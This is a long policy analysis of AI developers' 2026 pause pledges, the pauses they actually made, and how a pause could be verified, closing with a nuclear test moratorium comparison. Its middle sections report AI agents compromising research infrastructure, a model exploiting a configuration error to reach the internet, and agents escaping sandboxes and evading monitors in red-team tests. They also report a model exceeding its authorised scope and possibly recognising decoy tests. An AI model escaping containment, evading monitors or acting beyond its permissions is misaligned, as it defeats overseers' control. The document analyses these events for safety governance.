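Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the scheme builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Alder could therefore train a model that stayed just short of a threshold, then make it far more capable by letting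 it reason for longer. Altman and Brockman want other evaluations alongside perplexity, and these would have to catch such cases. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures to start a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

The memo's other principle is a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than anything in Amodei's outline, because it would hold back a system that had passed every safety test. But the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and in the memo Altman and Brockman don't give a figure, name an enforcer or propose a law. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),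 Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

### What they promise if no law comes

Amodei argues that the public should not rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone, because one careless company could endanger everyone. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Diario TI describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is an unconditional promise for now, but Anthropic could end the experiment without breaking its word.

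Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic was keeping to the wait. Tech Trenches points out that safety work is exempt and that the company decides which work counts as safety. Research on monitoring a model, for example, might well show how to make the next one more capable.

Each company's text also contains a sentence that sounds much stronger. After writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, Amodei adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not mention competitors, and in that respect it resembles an absolute standard. But it applies only if the company stops believing that AI can be built safely at all. Alder's staff could put the risk of their next model at 2 per cent, or even 20 per cent, and still believe that somebody could build AI safely with enough care, so the same promise would not oblige them to stop. Mowshowitz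 sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

In the memo from OpenAI, Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it, and they urge every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. The commitment resembles a conduct rule because it rules out one way of building superintelligence whatever rivals do. But it states a preference between two outcomes, and a company can always believe that it will build superintelligence without losing control. Before anyone could show that OpenAI had broken the commitment, the company would need to say what evidence would show that a project was surrendering control, and who would judge that evidence.

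But in the memo, Altman and Brockman also say that shared standards are essential to keep careful developers from falling behind, and they complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules. They cite their September pause as an example of this disadvantage, and they do not promise to pause again if shared standards are never adopted.

### Which bills do the companies support?

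Lobbying takes money and uses up political goodwill, so it is usually better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is. The longest-running fight has been over preemption, a federal law that would prevent states from making their own AI rules. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that the AI industry was pushing for preemption, although supporters had not found even 50 votes in the Senate. The industry also had new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and Brockman is a main donor to one of them, Leading the Future. His money was helping to oppose strict state rules a year before he signed a memo asking for limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he wants common standards instead of fifty state ones, but the memo includes no request for Congress to set common standards.

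Amodei's record fits his words better. He publicly fought preemption in 2025, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. In the second essay he says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care would have to pay for it even if it had complied with every AI regulation.

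But the bills Amodei endorses by name in that essay would restrain China rather than Anthropic. Mowshowitz lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and they are part of Amodei's argument that the United States can slow down more safely if it also holds back Chinese developers. Anthropic also reportedly backed a draft federal bill in October 2026. Its support would be strong evidence of its intentions if the draft let a regulator halt Anthropic's own training runs.

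Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. In the CBS interview, Amodei rejected a complete ban because it would give up AI's medical and other benefits. Casar responded to the November essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

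### Would the rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei aren't faking their fears. He is probably right, but sincere people can also propose rules that happen to protect their company.

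The economic version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than newcomers. Suppose testing, audits and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but half for a challenger earning $100 million. Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, which protects most start-ups but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, the company an incumbent would most like to stop.

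But some of the proposed rules would hurt the leaders most. If Alder must leave its newest model idle for 90 days while Birch catches up using methods Birch already has, Alder may lose most of a lead of a few months. A company interested only in protecting its position would be more likely to ask for expensive paperwork than for a limit on its own pace. A company that wanted regulation to shield it would also be unlikely to ask to remain fully liable.

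Freedom Bunker reports a further objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Amodei does want the regulator to follow clear procedures when it blocks a model, but an administration could still use that power against a company it disliked. Anthropic was in an open feud with the White House when Sacks made his accusation.

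### Trump's refusal

Alberto reports that Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins." Altman replied, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." Amodei answers in the second essay that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, especially if it keeps advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says.

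Amodei's figures support this answer only for a modest slowdown. If Gould and Bostock are right about the 60-day wait, and Chinese developers neither waited nor slowed down, the wait would use up a third to two-thirds of the lead he estimates the US has. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up all of it. To gain that much time without losing first place, the United States would have to widen its lead with export controls or persuade China to slow down too.

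China's state-run Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development and preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments did agree that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither government has to slow development when an incident is reported.

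## When developers paused in 2026, was it because of a pledge?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped planned work during 2026, and neither waited for a rival or a government to act first. In most cases they stopped because of how their own models behaved or because managers chose to. Only OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, a model it was preparing that summer, followed closely from a threshold the company had already published.

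The table lists the main pauses and withheld releases. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training stage that uses feedback to improve a model's behavior.

| When | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Testing of the model | Safety, by Amodei's account | About four months | Release |
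| July to August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Some other research; customer products | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The breach, and Astra's possible cyber abilities | More than two weeks | New safety and security requirements |
| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk training | Alignment and security | Several weeks | Unclear |
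| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Tests in which AI agents tried to escape | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs and a block on internet access |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Unclear |
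| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research; existing products | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Existing products | Misuse is too hard to detect | Open-ended | Better detection |

### OpenAI's pauses after its models broke out

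The July breach at Hugging Face led to the first of OpenAI's training pauses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down its container service for training, which keeps each task in a separate workspace, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed these tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume. During the two-week pause in RL training, staff attacked and repaired the environments in which the models learn.

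That same day, OpenAI disclosed a smaller pause with a different cause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's usual tests had not caught these failures, so the company paused access to the model.

The breach explains OpenAI's RL pause better than the company's pledge does. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI writes that it will respond to unacceptable safety risks, "including by slowing or stopping" its work, and that the pause put this commitment "into action". But the commitment names no threshold and leaves OpenAI free to choose another response, so the company could have kept it without pausing.

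OpenAI also introduced a rule for future emergencies. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is stricter than most pause pledges in one respect, because it calls for a pause even when the teams are unsure whether the alert is real. It also has no exception for competition. But it covers one activity at a time, not the development of a whole model.

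The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which may be a mistake for the 20th.

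During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it found weaknesses it hadn't known about. Some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws and barred internet access for frontier training.

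Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further vulnerabilities they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

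### Did a threshold hold back Astra?

The "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It required its strictest security for work on the model and kept a significant number of tasks paused until they met the new standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

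The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company gives it as the reason for its stricter security. It is harder to know what OpenAI would have done without it. The company was already rebuilding its defences after the breach, and it cites both developments as reasons for slowing down and holding back its largest RL run.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company therefore never had to hold back a model it had formally declared Critical. The pledge still seems to have worked roughly as intended, because OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks and accepted some delay, though a cynic might say that it waited to make the declaration until doing so had no consequences.

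OpenAI still judged its own evidence. Part of its case for release was a test with decoy targets, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model might also leave the decoys alone because it recognised them as a test.

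### Withheld releases and Anthropic's summer halt

Developers also held back models they had already trained. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after internal safety tests. The problem was the model's behavior, not a capability threshold it had crossed. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that OpenAI confirmed in November that it had postponed releases and paused training to improve security.

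Anthropic described its summer halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the RL environments it considered higher-risk. Amodei links to that post in his September essay when he names the risk of losing control of AI systems. This suggests that Anthropic halted because of its models' behaviour, as OpenAI did, rather than because of a threshold in its policy.

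### The six-week delay

Anthropic gives a different reason for postponing its pretraining run. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that the company did so to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of a security incident or a credible concern about one.

No published threshold required the delay either. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Meeting that threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop in any case. Its managers delayed at their own discretion.

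The prospectus describes a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights against theft. Amodei's essay describes a delay of at least six weeks and adds improving alignment as a second aim. The accounts are compatible, but the reason given to investors is protecting the company's most valuable property, which it might have done without any concern for catastrophic risk.

Anthropic stopped only part of its work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. This is also why Lifland estimates that such delays have little effect.

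Anthropic's staff changes might have a larger effect than the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Diario TI reports that more than 100 others are due to follow, including leaders of capabilities work. If they stay in their new jobs, Anthropic will have fewer people working on better ways to train models, and Lifland's estimate may be too low.

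Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that number doesn't show how many remain. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the run begin. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe the delay is real, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the model is safe to train when the delay ends.

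### What competitors did meanwhile

None of these pauses was conditional on what a rival did. In September Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become the norm until widely recognised safety standards existed. Yet OpenAI had already paused training on its own that summer, and it did so again later in September.

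OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and says it ranks first on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

Neon's release can't show how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so the delay had lasted at most 18 days when Neon came out, and Google had almost certainly trained Neon before the delay began. Any loss should appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have. Even then, outsiders won't know how good that model would have been without the extra work, or whether Google would have released the same models anyway.

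Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close the leading US companies are. If a developer with a 13-week lead fell six weeks behind its own schedule, it would lose nearly half that lead. On Lifland's estimate, it would lose only a few days. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't settle how much the delay set the company back.

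The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks on its own, despite the competitive pressure that employees described in their July petition. Anthropic also kept to its delay after Neon took first place on the coding index. This counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, although one index is a narrow measure of who is ahead.

This is weak evidence that a developer would pause for years, or while a rival was about to overtake it. The six-week delay was planned to be short, and Anthropic held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, it led by several months. The companies were also mostly fixing problems that their engineers knew how to fix and that threatened the companies themselves. An agent that escapes during training can damage OpenAI's own systems, and a thief who copies Anthropic's weights takes its main asset. A developer that paused because nobody knew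 how to align its next model could not plan a restart date, and most of the benefit of pausing would go to people outside the company.

### Staff who wanted training to stop

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times then drew on accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards.

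Another account appeared on 24 November in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the matter". The sources said researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. CoinGape adds that some researchers wanted to pause the training of increasingly powerful models, while others preferred to limit access to them.

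So many sources are good evidence of a real dispute. But Mint and CoinGape don't name them or report how many wanted training to stop, and people "familiar with" a dispute may not be taking part in it. The November report can't have caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company disclosed the delay a month earlier. Staff pressure in September may have contributed, though Amodei doesn't mention it among his reasons.

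An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed preparations for training a recent model in order to strengthen security. The remark supports the employees who wanted training to stop more than it supports those who would limit access. OpenAI's models broke out during testing and research inside the company, so withholding them from customers would not have prevented that.

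## Could anyone check that every developer had stopped?

If Birch had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did in September, it would have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI quietly resumed work. When Anthropic called in June for the option of a worldwide pause, it wrote that companies in several countries would have to stop together, under rules they could all verify. It also warned that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, The New Indian Express reported.

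How hard the checking would be depends on which work the pause forbids.

| Forbidden work | What an outsider could observe | How a developer might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining runs | Chip purchases, buildings, power use and cooling; inside, thousands of linked chips busy for weeks | Spread the run over many sites, or call it something else |
| Reinforcement learning | The same buildings, but much of the work is a model writing answers, as it does for customers | Mix it with customer traffic |
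| Using models for AI research in-house | Almost nothing from outside; usage logs and conversations from inside | Describe it as safety work |
| Algorithmic research | Almost nothing from outside; code and small experiments from inside | Run it on a few chips |
| Release | A public launch, or weights that anyone can download | Give a few customers private access |

### Why large runs are easier to detect

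In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would regulate training runs by size. It would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twenty times the 10^24 limit.

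An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about five years to complete a banned run, while 10,000 would take three days. To finish quickly, a developer therefore needs many chips in one place, and these are hard to hide.

A small experiment that takes 10^21 operations would keep 16 chips busy for less than two days, and it might reveal how to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Every limit based on operations would then allow models that previously took up to twice that many operations to train.

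METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. Somebody who only counted chips would therefore have missed the acceleration. Anthropic had not released the models behind it, so watching only product launches would not have revealed them either.

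### Records of chip use

Checking starts with counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so their sales records show where most of them went, but not where smuggled chips ended up. Inspectors can then set aside hardware that is too weak for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, would exclude most ordinary processors and most graphics chips not intended for data centres. It would exclude small clusters too, but warns that developers are getting better at distributed training, which combines chips at different sites. About 320 H100s could complete a banned training run in three months if the links between sites caused no delay. They could be split into 20 clusters of 16, each small enough to fall outside the draft treaty's rule.

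For the chips that remain, the developer declares what each one did and for how long, and inspectors compare the total with the chip-hours available. Suppose Birch has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Birch declares 6.5 million for customers and permitted research, and 500,000 for repairs and idle time. The missing 200,000 are less than 3 per cent of the total, but they are enough for 2.9 × 10^23 operations. If the same number went undeclared every 30 days, Birch could finish a banned run in three and a half months, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every hour.

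Birch could also lie about what the declared hours were for. To catch this, the chips, or devices attached to them, would record samples of the work, and inspectors would repeat some of it to check that the results matched. But a model can give slightly different results for the same input, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control this variation and to account for calculations that a developer runs more than once.

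Sales records and usage logs exist now, but a developer can edit its own logs. Recording devices that a determined government could not tamper with are not yet available. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies it describes.

Shutting down all AI chips would be much easier to verify, but MIRI's paper on mechanisms calls this undesirable because some of those chips may be running critical services or creating a great deal of economic value.

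### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would first have to find the data centers. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales should reveal the largest ones, since 100,000 advanced chips draw as much power as a small city. At each site, inspectors would count the chips, check their type and how they are linked, attach monitoring devices, and return later without notice.

Inspectors could count the chips in a known building with existing technology, but they would need permission to enter, which no treaty yet gives to foreign inspectors. Hidden sites are harder to check, because the 320 chips in the example above need less than half a megawatt and could sit in an ordinary office building.

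Both sides would also have reasons to distrust the equipment. A Chinese developer might fear that a monitoring device was copying its model weights, and American inspectors might fear that a hidden circuit in the chips was falsifying the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses how to search for such hardware backdoors at scale. This distrust matters for a joint pause because a company that suspects inspectors of stealing its main asset will probably keep them out.

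### Have the promised evaluators started work?

Evaluators with near-employee access could see research plans, code and internal use of models, which chip records don't show. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

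These terms are a clear improvement. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. In METR's November assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

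That concern is reasonable, but it should be less of an obstacle in a pause. An evaluator could report, without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods, that the company was not training any model above the agreed limit.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

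OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, so their work has barely begun. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the insides of its models. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the task closest to verifying a pause.

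Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a secret training run, Apollo might have to withhold that information while looking for other evidence, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Google, Meta and xAI promised outside assessment in the White House accord, but the assessors need not work inside the companies. A joint pause would require evaluators inside all of these companies and their Chinese competitors.

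### Reports from staff

Employees may be the best source of evidence about algorithmic research. A reporting scheme would give them a confidential channel to an outside body, protection from dismissal and an investigator who can follow up their reports. If a secret project needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95^50). With 10 people it falls to 40 per cent, so staff reports will become less reliable as models take over more of the research.

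The chances are not really independent either, because punishing one whistleblower can silence the rest. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz writes that the firings, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to evaluators.

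California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but it wouldn't necessarily cover those who report a broken promise to pause. A worker in a country whose government was itself hiding the project would need far more protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but it is hard to be confident that any scheme would work.

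### Can developers compare their models by perplexity?

OpenAI proposes measuring the models themselves, which would detect gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, scores of 0.99 and 0.76 correspond to choosing among about 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely options.

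Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither the limit nor a date.

Laboratories' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into different units, called tokens. A model's loss on a text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both have a total loss of 2,400 on the same 12,000-byte file. Alder's model divides the file into 3,000 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while Birch's divides it into 4,000 shorter tokens and scores 0.60. If the limit were 0.68 per token, Birch would appear to have gone well past it and Alder would appear to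 be nowhere near it, even though their models predict the file equally well.

Dividing the loss by the length of the file solves this problem. Both models then score 2,400 / (12,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits per byte. But the choice of test data still matters, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels.

Microsoft avoided both difficulties by using the same tokens as OpenAI and, with permission, the same test data. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So companies can compare models if they cooperate, but the test would no longer be fair if a developer had trained on the data.

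Perplexity can fail to capture very large gains. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though they are almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A change of tokens between the two models may distort the comparison, but a limit based on perplexity alone would probably have done little to slow that progress.

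A limit would change developers' incentives too. A low score helps a developer attract customers, but a developer near the limit would benefit from a high score, which it could get by submitting an older version of its model. The evaluator, rather than the developer, would therefore have to choose which model to test.

### How long could a partial pause last?

If only US companies stopped, the time available would depend on how far behind the others were. Amodei estimates that China is six to twelve months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was about three months.

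These estimates are fairly old and compare only released models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported in November, so the true gap may be wider. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models.

If US companies paused, the Chinese developers would close a seven-month lag in seven months only if they advanced as fast as the leaders did over the same ground. At half that speed, catching up would take fourteen months. They could well be slower, because Anthropic's own pace has doubled within a year and because they would have no new US models to learn from. But methods leak, and engineers left idle by a pause can take jobs elsewhere. On these figures, a partial pause of six months to a year seems possible, but it would use up most or all of the lead.

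Open-weight models shorten the useful time further, because anyone with enough chips can continue training them during the pause. If their developers kept going and the three-month lag held, the public could soon download models as capable as those the paused companies had considered too dangerous to develop further.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

A longer pause would need China's participation. Besides the incident hotline, the US and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments.

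Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the hotline would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Mandatory domestic reporting would be a useful foundation for verifying a pause.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions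 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, then testing before release, then a speed limit on models that improve themselves, and finally a full pause. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had hoped to exchange best practices for testing models, which is less than a shared testing requirement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control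 treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The dispute between the United States and China over chips is also getting worse. Three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Such controls may put China further behind, but they also encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, which don't appear in American sales records.

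### The nuclear test moratorium

Rival powers have stopped dangerous work before without agreeing on inspection. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend nuclear tests, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. They did, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same.

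The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its promise, but that the country would still refrain from testing for the time being. If he had enforced his condition, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, the three powers stopped testing for almost three years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to verify the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958. That summer, experts from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, but the governments argued over how many on-site inspections to allow and how well instruments could tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each side relied on its own detectors. The United States also secretly carried out dozens of nuclear experiments at Los Alamos, with yields equivalent to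 a few pounds of explosive at most. Eisenhower's government did not count these as weapons tests, and a paused AI developer could easily decide, similarly, that small training runs do not break its pledge.

The formal American commitment had expired by the end of 1959, and Eisenhower promised only to give notice before resuming tests. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It had evidently been preparing in secret, and it carried out dozens more tests that autumn. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but was not ready for a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the Soviet Union gained several months by having kept up its preparations.

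The precedent is encouraging about how long an informal stop can last, but it depended heavily on other countries being able to detect large nuclear explosions without anyone's permission, from shaking ground or fallout. A training run gives no such signal. When the three powers signed a treaty in 1963, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspection. A similar agreement for AI would ban large training runs but allow small experiments, which can produce better algorithms that make large runs unnecessary.

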